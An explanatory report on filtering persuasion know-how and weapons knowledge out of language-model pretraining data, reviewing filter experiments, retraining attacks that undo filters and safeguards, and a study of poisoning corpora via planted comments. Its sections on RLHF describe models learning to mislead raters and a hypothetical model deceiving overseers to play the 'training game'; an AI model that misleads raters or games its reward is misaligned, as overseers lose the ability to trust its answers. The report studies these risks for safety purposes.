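# Filtering persuasion know-how out of pretraining data, compared with filtering weapons knowledge

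## What is a pretraining filter, and why would anyone remove knowledge of persuasion?

Pretraining data filtering removes text from a language model's training material before training starts, to limit what the model learns. Developers have used it mostly to remove hazard knowledge, meaning specific technical knowledge that helps someone make or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. In principle, the same method could remove persuasion know-how, meaning knowledge of what changes people's beliefs, feelings and choices, and skill in using it. The reason to do this is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a model that has learned what sways people might get good ratings for bad answers. Nobody appears to have published a model pretrained on a corpus filtered for persuasion, so claims about persuasion filters rest on inference from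 experiments with weapons filters and from work on related problems.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large number of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs text through the network from a pretraining corpus, an enormous collection of documents mostly from the internet. The model predicts each next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of research, puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months of work for tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody tells the model which facts to keep, and it picks up virology,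 grammar, recipes and sales patter in the same way, because each helps it predict some of the text.

The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then refine it in post-training, which includes further training on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) breaks RLHF into three steps. The developer collects evaluations of the model's outputs from people called raters, trains a second model (the reward model) to imitate those evaluations, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The reward model stands in for the raters because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

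Developers can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically and reward the correct ones. But according to Bengio and colleagues, training models to be helpful and harmless in general still relies mainly on human feedback.

### How a filter works

A pretraining filter is a procedure that scores pieces of the corpus before training begins and removes those above a threshold. The first step in building one is to choose a filter target, the content it should remove. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) chose text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

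The next step is to gather labelled examples, some on target and some not. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 24,453 scientific papers on biothreat proxy knowledge (fairly harmless expert biology that stands in for hazard knowledge in experiments) and 66,360 papers on general biology. Papers alone would have been poor training material for a filter meant for the whole web, so the researchers had a language model rewrite many of them as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added labelled web pages.

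The developer uses such examples to train a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be on target. The classifier has to be cheap to run because it may have to scan the entire corpus. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the classifier that did best on labelled test documents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model, but scanning everything with it would have cost too much, so they used a far smaller one. The developer then deletes the documents that score above a threshold and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. Deleting documents after training would not change the model, because they have already affected its weights.

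To find out what the filter changed, Chen and colleagues trained models in pairs, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples. Otherwise the filtered model might have done worse because it had less training data.

Two numbers describe how well a filter does its job. Recall is the share of the target content that it catches. Precision is the share of what it removes that really is target content. Suppose that a corpus holds 1,000 documents and that 20 of them explain how to make a weapon. An imaginary classifier might give these results:

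| Threshold | Documents removed | On target | Innocent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 19 | 76 | 95% | 20% |

Lowering the threshold never restores a removed document, so recall can only rise or stay the same. But the classifier was less sure about the extra documents that a lower threshold removes. They may include a disguised recipe for a poison, but also a news report about a chemical attack, a school lesson on enzymes and a thriller. The loss of useful text, and of the abilities a model would have learned from it, is called collateral.

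O'Brien and colleagues knowingly removed a lot of harmless text. With a classifier threshold of 0.0105, they removed about 5 per cent of the documents in the last phase of pretraining, compared with about 2 per cent at a threshold of 0.5. Their simplest filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a list. On test documents, it had a recall of about 98 per cent and a precision of between 44 and 58 per cent. Its precision would probably be lower on the open web, where targeted documents are rare, than on the test set, where they made up more than a third of the total. The rarer the targeted documents are, the larger the share of harmless text among those the filter flags. In their main corpus of about 410 million documents, a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless document in a hundred would discard about four million.

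### The case for filtering weapons knowledge

A developer can also act after pretraining to stop a model from giving out weapons knowledge. The usual step is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and users keep finding phrasings that avoid the refusal. Another method, unlearning, is additional training that aims to erase chosen knowledge from a finished model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether it does. They applied unlearning to a set of largely unrelated facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining should not have taught the model those remaining facts, yet it recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. This suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the facts rather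 than removed them. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports an even easier reversal, in which further training on ordinary web text restored unlearned biology knowledge, in most cases within 100 training steps.

Deeb and Roger also define removal exactly. For example, if unlearning has truly removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the weights should be the same, apart from chance, as if the other year had been correct. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A filter that caught every mention of a fact would meet this standard almost automatically, because the training text would contain no trace of it. Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to facts that nobody could practically guess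 from more general information.

The basic case for filtering is that nobody can extract knowledge from a model that never learned it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) start by arguing that adversaries easily bypass fixes made after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood far more retraining on the filtered subject than models with safeguards added after training.

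*Position* (2026), a paper on how safety techniques could serve censors, points out that information filtered out of pretraining can still reach a model through later instruction or text in the prompt. Deeb and Roger called filtering impractical because the corpus is so large and pretraining would have to be run again. That objection is serious for a model that already exists, but the extra computation looks small for one that a developer is about to train anyway. O'Brien and colleagues put it at under 1 per cent of the computation required for training.

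### The case for filtering persuasion know-how

Part of the worry about persuasion, as with weapons, is that bad actors could misuse what a model knows. Deeb and Roger list knowledge of how to manipulate people alongside knowledge of cyberattacks and bioweapons as examples. The exact definition of manipulation is disputed, but it is roughly influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it. Filtering out this knowledge would protect the public from malicious users of the model. Another reason to filter it out does not involve malicious users.

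Wen and colleagues separate three things that people tend to lump together as "reward": whether an answer is correct, whether a rater under time pressure approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, and the developer hopes correctness will rise with it. Rater exploitation occurs when a model gains approval through raters' errors instead of better answers.

Suppose a rater who is not an accountant has three minutes to compare two answers to a tax question. One answer says a deduction probably does not apply and mentions an exception. The other says flatly that it does apply and cites a numbered rule, which is about something else. The rater prefers the second answer because it sounds more confident. After training on many comparisons like this one, the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, and training then makes the language model sound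 more confident whether or not it is right, even though nobody intended to deceive anyone. Earlier studies cited by Wen and colleagues found that people approve flawed answers when they are assertive, flattering or long. In Wen and colleagues' own experiments, training raised human approval but barely changed correctness.

A model could hit on a confident tone by trial and error, without reading about rhetoric. The argument for a filter therefore also depends on the premise that a model which has read widely about human weaknesses will find more of these tricks, find them sooner, or find ones that raters are less likely to notice. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company training a much more capable model on human feedback across many difficult tasks, until it understands both its own training and the psychology of the people who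 designed it. Because human judgement errs in systematic ways, such a model would earn more reward by sometimes deceiving people than by always being honest. Cotra calls this playing the "training game". Her scenario is deliberately simplified, with a company that takes only the most obvious precautions, and she does not present it as her main expectation. But it depends partly on the model's knowledge of human psychology, which a persuasion filter might reduce.

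In *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Kumar and Garrabrant argued for a more drastic step, which is to build AI systems without models of people. Their example is a system that designs a city's transit network. If the system has no model of what people approve of, a design that looks good to human inspectors is fairly strong evidence of a good design. A system with such a model may have fitted the design to the inspectors. They compare this to a student who studies past papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark becomes weaker evidence of what the student knows. They add that a system with accurate models of people could easily become one that uses those models to manipulate them.

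They also give reasons why the advice is hard to follow. A transit network is for people, so even the task description contains information about them, and it is hard to specify useful work for a system that knows nothing about what people want. They suggest that a system trained in an artificial virtual world would be much less likely to form models of people than one trained on human text. A persuasion filter is only a partial measure by that standard, because the model would still be trained on all other kinds of human text.

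The closest a developer has come to proposing to filter out persuasion knowledge is a suggestion by Chen and colleagues to remove AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive its overseers or cheat its reward, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. They hope the resulting models would be less able and less inclined to misbehave in these ways. However, this filter would target writing about misconduct by AI systems, which is a much narrower body of text than writing about how to influence people.

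Post-training on human ratings rewards whatever wins approval, so it would give a model without persuasion know-how an incentive to develop some. A weapons filter would not face the same pressure, because nothing in ordinary post-training rewards a model for working out how to culture a pathogen.

### Where each kind of knowledge sits

Before that question arises, someone has to find the text. Much hazard knowledge sits in technical writing, which is easy to recognise. The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used consists largely of the names of viruses, enzymes, cell lines and laboratory methods, and more than nine in ten documents in their main corpus contained too few of these terms to need further checking. Persuasion has no comparable vocabulary. A novel in which one character talks another into marriage teaches something about what moves people, as do advertisements, wartime speeches,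 sales manuals and self-help books on making friends. *Position* makes a similar distinction for filters in general: keyword matching is better suited to removing specific facts, while removing abstract concepts and viewpoints requires a trained classifier and more technical skill.

Deeb and Roger's restriction on their definition of removal matters here too, because a model could infer from enough dialogue that people tend to trust a confident speaker, even if no sentence in the corpus states it. A laboratory protocol is much harder to reconstruct from text about other things.

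## How have biothreat and weapons knowledge been filtered out, and did it work?

Two research groups, O'Brien et al. and Chen et al., pretrained language models on text from which they had removed weapons-related material. The models then did worse on questions about that material, with little or no loss on other subjects. The drop was large in O'Brien et al.'s experiment and small in Chen et al.'s. Both groups tested knowledge of related facts, not the ability to build a weapon. O'Brien et al. also found that a filtered model can still use the missing information when someone puts it in the prompt.

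### The keyword list and the classifier

To identify dangerous biology, O'Brien and colleagues used papers on biothreat proxy knowledge that experts had already collected for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of test questions that Li and colleagues released in 2024. They ran 15,231 of these papers through Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary writing. They then used the same model to check whether each term, taken alone, related to biological risk. They also compared the papers with others on general biology, and kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in the target papers. The final list had 6,178 terms.

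A document with two or more of these terms went to a second stage, where a classifier scored it. The classifier was a version of ModernBERT, a small language model suited to sorting text, which the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored long documents in pieces, and the filter removed the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold.

Their strongest filter used the keyword list alone, without the classifier. It removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main corpus, or roughly 35 million. A published sample of the list suggests why the number was so high for a narrow subject. It includes "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so an ordinary news article about Covid vaccines could contain enough listed terms to be deleted. When the researchers also applied the classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94 per cent, which means the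 classifier scored nearly nine in ten of the documents caught by the keyword list as probably harmless.

The researchers then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The first 500 billion came from English web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final phase of pretraining, were half web pages and half more specialised material, such as academic papers, Wikipedia and worked instructions. To give every model the same amount of training, the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models.

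### Testing what the models had learned

The biology part of WMDP consists of four-option multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to test biothreat proxy knowledge. One question asks which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A model that can answer such questions may be closer to being useful to an attacker, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the test does not measure dangerous ability directly. Dangerous ability might also require interpreting images or carrying out long tasks with software tools. Nobody in these experiments tried to make anything in a laboratory.

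A model can also guess well on the test without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the options without the questions, all three picked the right answer to 405 questions, almost a third of the test. The researchers removed those questions and used the remaining 868. They also made a second version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together. For this version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

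The table gives the results O'Brien and colleagues report for an unfiltered model and three filtered ones. The last four rows are standard tests of general ability.

| Test | No filter | Keyword list only | Keyword list, plus classifier in the final phase | Keyword list and classifier throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology proxy questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| Biology proxy questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25.7% |
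| Knowledge of 57 subjects (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 43.9% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| Guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% | 51.8% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% | 55.4% |

The filtered models score at about chance when the answer options are hidden, but about ten points above chance when the options are shown. Some of that margin may come from real biology that the filter missed, but some probably comes from skill at multiple-choice tests. To check whether the filtered models did badly only because the filter had removed multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on about 99,000 such questions from other subjects. Both models improved by about two points and the gap between them remained, so the filtered model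 does seem to know less biology.

The general scores hardly changed, except that two of the filtered models did five to seven points better than the unfiltered one at guessing the last word of a passage. Removing virology has no obvious connection with that skill, so the difference may come from the change in the mix of text or from chance variation between training runs. Either way, the keyword-filtered model's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU is too small to support much of a conclusion. MMLU also includes questions on virology and other biology, where the filter was meant to cause some loss.

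The more selective filters did almost as well as the keyword list. Using the classifier to check flagged documents throughout training kept many that the keyword list alone would have deleted, yet the model's biology scores were about the same. Much of what the strongest filter removed therefore seems to have contributed little to the knowledge the researchers wanted to keep out. Better classifiers could probably reduce the one-in-twelve figure, which O'Brien and colleagues regard as an engineering problem rather than a limit of the method.

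A bigger reservation is that even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of biology. The researchers stopped training it once it passed 50 per cent on the full biology test, to save money for more experiments. On the 868 harder questions it scored 43 per cent, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model of similar size, scored 65 per cent.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues targeted more than biology and compared six ways of identifying harmful documents. In one, they trained a small language model on labelled examples. In another, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of harmful content and asked it to flag matching documents. They also compared two language models, one of which had extra exposure to weapons text. If that model predicted a document much better than the other did, the document was probably about weapons. The methods that needed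 the least compute examined pairs of neighbouring words or searched for names from a list.

The researchers had no labeled documents for comparing the classifiers, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote the harmful documents by answering questions from WMDP, and the ordinary version wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The researchers scored most of the classifiers by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small trained model scored 0.94.

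The researchers used the small model as a filter when pretraining new models, which they then tested on WMDP. Accuracy fell from 33.7 per cent without the filter to 30.8 per cent with it, each with a margin of about 0.4 points. They describe this 2.9-point drop as a 33 per cent reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Measured that way, accuracy fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

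This is a reasonable way to measure the effect, because no filter should push a model below chance. But it makes a small change look substantial when the unfiltered model is barely better than guessing. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter removed about 42 per cent of the model's advantage over chance when the options were shown, and all of it when they were hidden. The comparison is rough, since the two groups used different models, filters and selections of questions.

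Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or harmless chemistry and biology, though the mathematics results varied too much to support a strong conclusion. The chemistry and biology test is the most informative, because an overly broad weapons filter would do most of its damage there. They also chose among filter thresholds, and their headline figure comes from one that clearly lowered scores on weapons questions without clearly lowering them elsewhere.

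One of their results suggests that a filter's score on labelled documents may not predict how well it works in training. The researchers tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored best on the labelled documents. Models trained with this filter did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained with no filter. Presumably the large model reviewed only what the small one had flagged, and cleared documents that the filter should have removed.

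Chen and colleagues give two possible explanations. The first is that the synthetic documents, which were all a model's answers to exam questions, look different from real ones, so a high score on them may not predict performance on forum posts, patents or scanned reports very well. The second is that harmfulness may be hard to define in written instructions and easier for a classifier to learn from labelled examples. They discovered the failure only by pretraining models with the combination and testing them.

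### How well does the gap survive retraining?

O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker who retrains an open-weight model. They trained their finished models twice through the expert-selected papers that had defined the filter, for a total of about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. They compared the filtered models with models that had a safeguard called circuit breaking, which is extra training after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject.

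Before any attack, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the options were shown, and filtering did slightly better when they were hidden. The researchers estimated that filtering resisted retraining more than ten times as well as the earlier safeguards. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training on the same articles did not change the filtered models' biology scores, as one would expect if the knowledge was absent rather than suppressed.

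Ten thousand steps is still not much, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would now cost less than 100 dollars in computing time for someone who already had the right text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be harder to get than the computing time. Li and colleagues spent more than 200,000 dollars making the WMDP tests and document collections, which cover only fairly harmless material. Truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble, although nobody has measured how many an attacker would need.

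O'Brien and colleagues also tried to add to the protection from filtering by teaching the model wrong facts. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the final phase of pretraining. On most of their tests this did not help, and it often raised the model's biology scores. They suspect the false papers still made the model more familiar with the language of biology, which helped it guess.

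Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with medical knowledge. They pretrained models on a filtered corpus, but at intervals they also adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text. A billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This method goes beyond filtering, since the developer needs to keep the unwanted text and train against it.

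### When the information is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a filtered model could use biology it had never learned. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the expert collection and had it write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The researchers then tested their models with and without the abstracts.

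The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. They lacked particular facts but could still read a technical passage and find the answer in it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination of the safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. If a model finds a dangerous passage with a search tool, its user could have found the same passage, so the model adds less than it might seem to. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for the result in models that a company keeps on its own servers, which it could train without the dangerous material and connect to a restricted database only for trusted users.

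### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Biological sequence models learn from the letters that stand for the building blocks of genes or proteins, much as language models learn from text. Their training data is easier to filter than ordinary prose, because public databases already label each sequence with the organism it comes from. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

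To find out how well this works, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They removed different groups of viral proteins from the training data, ranging from only the proteins of viruses that infect humans to all viral proteins and their close relatives. They tested whether the models could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch.

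The filter worked better on larger models. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting viral mutations, while those trained without viruses gained only 36 per cent as much. On non-viral proteins, both improved by almost the same amount. Rathi and Radford, who removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, had found a similar trend in language models. This trend is relevant to the two weapons experiments, which had weak starting scores. A filter may have more effect on a larger model because that model would otherwise have learned more. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance could explain some of the differences.

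A small part of the data mattered much more than the rest. In models with 650 million weights, removing the proteins of human-infecting viruses, 0.11 per cent of the entries, worsened the overall prediction of viral proteins almost two thirds as much as removing 4.8 per cent of the entries. Most of the loss in the largest model came from one family, the retroviruses. Removing some families had little effect on performance with others, so the models had learned about each family mainly from its own proteins.

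Maiwald and colleagues undid the filter by retraining, restoring even the largest model's lost performance for less than 80 dollars in computing time. The cost rose with the size of the model, and they think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. Data would not be an obstacle, because most viral protein sequences are public. Training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins also restored some of the ability, closing 63 per cent of the largest filtered model's original gap with the unfiltered model on viral mutations. The unfiltered model stayed ahead because it also improved with the same training.

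### What developers disclose

Several large companies say they filter harmful material out of their pretraining data, but they give few details. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found such statements in documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, including the model card (a published description of a model) for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. In these documents, no company explained precisely what it had removed, how it had found the material, how much there was, or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these filters are closer to the one that eliminated a model's advantage over guessing or the one that lowered its score by three points. The post by Chen and colleagues gives much more detail, but it describes an experiment rather than the training of a released model.

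Filtering has become standard advice. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it one of the most durable defences currently available for open-weight models. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models. The framework recommends combining filtering with other safeguards, partly because researchers have not yet established which training text leads to which abilities. Its guidance is general and does not describe a filter that Z.AI itself uses.

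### Why weapons text made a workable target

Before O'Brien and colleagues began, experts had already done the most laborious part of the work by collecting thousands of papers considered hazardous and thousands considered harmless. The researchers could train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. They acknowledge that they did not try to decide where the line between hazardous and harmless knowledge should be. In practice, they treated the WMDP questions as the definition of what the model should not know.

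They also had a test that matched the filter closely. The expert collection includes the papers that Li and colleagues used to write the WMDP questions, so a filter built from it was well suited to lowering the score. This made it easy to see that the filter had worked, but the test may overstate how well, because the filter could have missed any dangerous documents unlike those in the collection without affecting the score. Even so, a test of this kind is hard to do without. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, it showed that a filter had failed despite looking excellent on labelled documents.

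Finally, the subject has its own vocabulary, so a crude word list could catch almost all of the target papers. The list's mistakes were mostly removals of harmless documents, and general test scores hardly fell. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small subset of documents, but not for general dispositions such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. The protein experiments fit the first half of that idea, since a tiny fraction of the data accounted for most of the lost ability. Whether a persuasion filter could work the same way depends first on whether persuasion know-how is concentrated in a similarly small part of the corpus.

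## How is knowledge of persuasion spread through text, compared with weapons knowledge?

Persuasion know-how is probably spread across far more documents than weapons knowledge, with each document containing only a little of it. Nobody appears to have measured this directly. The evidence comes from surveys of the contents of web text, a study that traced models' answers back to the documents that influenced them, and experiments in which models inferred facts that no training document stated.

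### Measuring concentration

Suppose a developer knew how much each document in a corpus adds to some ability of the model, and ranked the documents from the largest contribution to the smallest. If there are N documents with contributions c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ c_N, the share that the top 1 per cent carries is

S = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_{N/100}) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

Let S be the share of an ability that comes from the 1 per cent of documents that contribute most to it. If every document contributes equally, S is 1 per cent. If S is 95 per cent, the knowledge is concentrated, and a filter that found those documents could remove nearly all of the ability by deleting them. The same deletion would leave 97 per cent of the ability in place if the knowledge were diffuse, with an S of 3 per cent.

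The formula assumes that contributions add up, which is not quite true. If a thousand web pages reproduce the same laboratory protocol, deleting any one changes almost nothing, but deleting all of them removes the protocol. A better test for a filter is to delete the top-ranked documents together, train a new model and measure how much of the ability it has lost. Maiwald and colleagues did something close to this with viral proteins and found that knowledge of them was concentrated.

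### One lesson in five kinds of text

A virology protocol specifies a cell line, a temperature, a growth medium and a number of days. These details are hard to guess without having read that protocol or a similar one, and they rarely appear in text about other subjects. Copies and paraphrases use much the same technical terms, so O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list could find them.

By contrast, the knowledge that people tend to trust a confident speaker appears in many kinds of text. In a novel, a widow gives her savings to a swindler who names a bank and an interest rate without hesitating, and she dismisses her honest nephew's stammered warning. An advertisement promises without qualification that a cream removes wrinkles in two weeks. A speech transcript marks applause only after the unqualified promises. A sales guide tells readers never to begin a sentence with "I think". In a forum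 argument about a broken boiler, users thank someone for a confident but wrong diagnosis and don't reply to the person who gave the right one with three caveats.

Only the sales guide states the rule. The novel, the speech and the quarrel show someone speaking and someone else responding, so training a model to predict them can teach it how the two are connected. The advertisement is weaker evidence because it doesn't show whether anyone bought the cream, but a model could still learn from it what a sales pitch sounds like. A filter aimed at explicit advice on persuasion would delete the guide and leave the other four.

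The guide may well contribute more than any one of the others, and so might a psychology paper that names a technique and measures its effect. Persuasion know-how could therefore have a concentrated part, made up of explicit instruction and research, and a much larger diffuse part that a reader would absorb from almost any text about people.

### What web corpora contain

Surveys of web text give some idea of how large the diffuse part might be. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. They had a large language model label sample pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels and used them to label the whole corpus.

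The table shows some of the formats as percentages of the corpus. The last two columns each show the mix that remains after keeping only the pages that score highest on a common quality filter. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them for resemblance to a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
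|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Product pages, spam and advertisements, which exist mainly to sell, make up 13.7 per cent of the corpus. Blogs, comments, reviews and creative writing, where people often argue, plead or describe others doing so, bring the total to almost half. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues' strongest weapons filter removed about one document in twelve.

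Each quality filter cuts the selling formats by about two thirds, so developers who use such filters already remove a lot of sales text, though for other reasons. But DCLM-fasttext also raises the share of comment sections by half and almost triples the share of creative writing, so a model using its output would train on fewer sales pitches and more arguments and stories.

A search for dangerous biology could reasonably start with science and technology, which makes up 4.1 per cent of the corpus, and health, which makes up 6.5 per cent. Persuasion has no equivalent starting point, because it could plausibly appear under politics (7.9 per cent), finance and business (7.5), religion (4.8) or social life (4.8), or in text about an everyday product such as a boiler. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format were nearly independent. When they used an algorithm to group pages by similarity,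 the groups followed topic much more closely than format. This suggests that documents on a technical subject tend to form a recognisable cluster, while text with a shared purpose, such as selling, is scattered across clusters.

Other surveys use different categories but give similar figures for selling. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) labels web text by register, the kind of language used for a particular situation and purpose. In English, 10.8 per cent was "informative persuasion", 18.1 per cent narrative, 6.5 per cent discussion and 5.4 per cent opinion. Another 23.6 per cent received more than one label. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), *Promotion* makes up 12 to 20 per cent of the Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian collections.

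These figures don't estimate how much text is persuasive, because pages are labeled by their main purpose and different schemes define the categories differently. *ChatGPT* (2023), a paper on automatic genre identification, sets out a scheme in which "promotion" covers advertisements and online shops, while persuasive essays and political propaganda fall under "opinion" with reviews and blogs. Counting only the pages labeled "promotion" would therefore miss those essays and propaganda.

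The mix also depends on the collection method. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) compares a general crawl of British websites with a corpus of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The Reddit-based corpus leaned towards argument, while the British one had considerably more advertising and shopping pages.

Persuasion is unevenly spread even within a single genre. In *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016), annotators read 990 comments and forum posts on six controversial topics and judged only 524 of them (53 per cent) to be persuasive and on topic, so a text's appearance in a comment section is weak evidence that it is persuasive.

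A better survey would score each passage for how persuasive it is. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) did this for storytelling in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. They trained classifiers to rate passages on 11 features, including how much a passage conveys a character's emotions, reasoning and conflicts, and applied them to about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. They found that storytelling is a matter of degree and varies so much within each source that they consider choosing whole sources too coarse a way to control it. They oversampled passages with narrative content, so their data do not show how much of the corpus is narrative. But their result fits the idea that pretraining data contains people's motives and reactions in many kinds of text besides novels.

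Genre surveys also measure only how common certain kinds of text are, while S depends on how much a model learns from each document. A million near-identical product pages might add less to a model's understanding of people than one good novel.

### Persuasive passages on unrelated pages

Some persuasive text appears on pages about other subjects, often because a visitor posted it there. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a propagandist could get text into a pretraining corpus by commenting on ordinary websites. They simulated this with pages from Common Crawl, without posting anything on real sites. They replaced existing comments with short question-and-answer passages promoting a claim, then ran the pages through the steps a developer would use to prepare a corpus.

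They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the 181,857 pages they scanned. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. Of the pages that still had one, 28.8 per cent passed rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4 per cent of those passed a test for English, and 47.1 per cent of the remainder passed a quality filter. That is about 5.5 per cent for the three filters together. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus is therefore

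0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

This is a small fraction, but Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus whose preparation Graf and colleagues imitated. The filters score whole documents, so a 40-word pitch below a long article has little effect on the result. Pages with planted comments passed the filters slightly less often than pages with their original comments (5.5 against 7.2 per cent), but the researchers do not consider the difference significant.

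Whether persuasive text enters the training data depends on how it reaches a web page as well as on what it says. Advertisements placed by automated auction are missing from the pages that Common Crawl saves because they load separately. Some developers also remove comments during extraction, as Burchell and colleagues did. This takes little effort and removes one source of persuasive text, although discussion still made up 6.5 per cent of their English collection.

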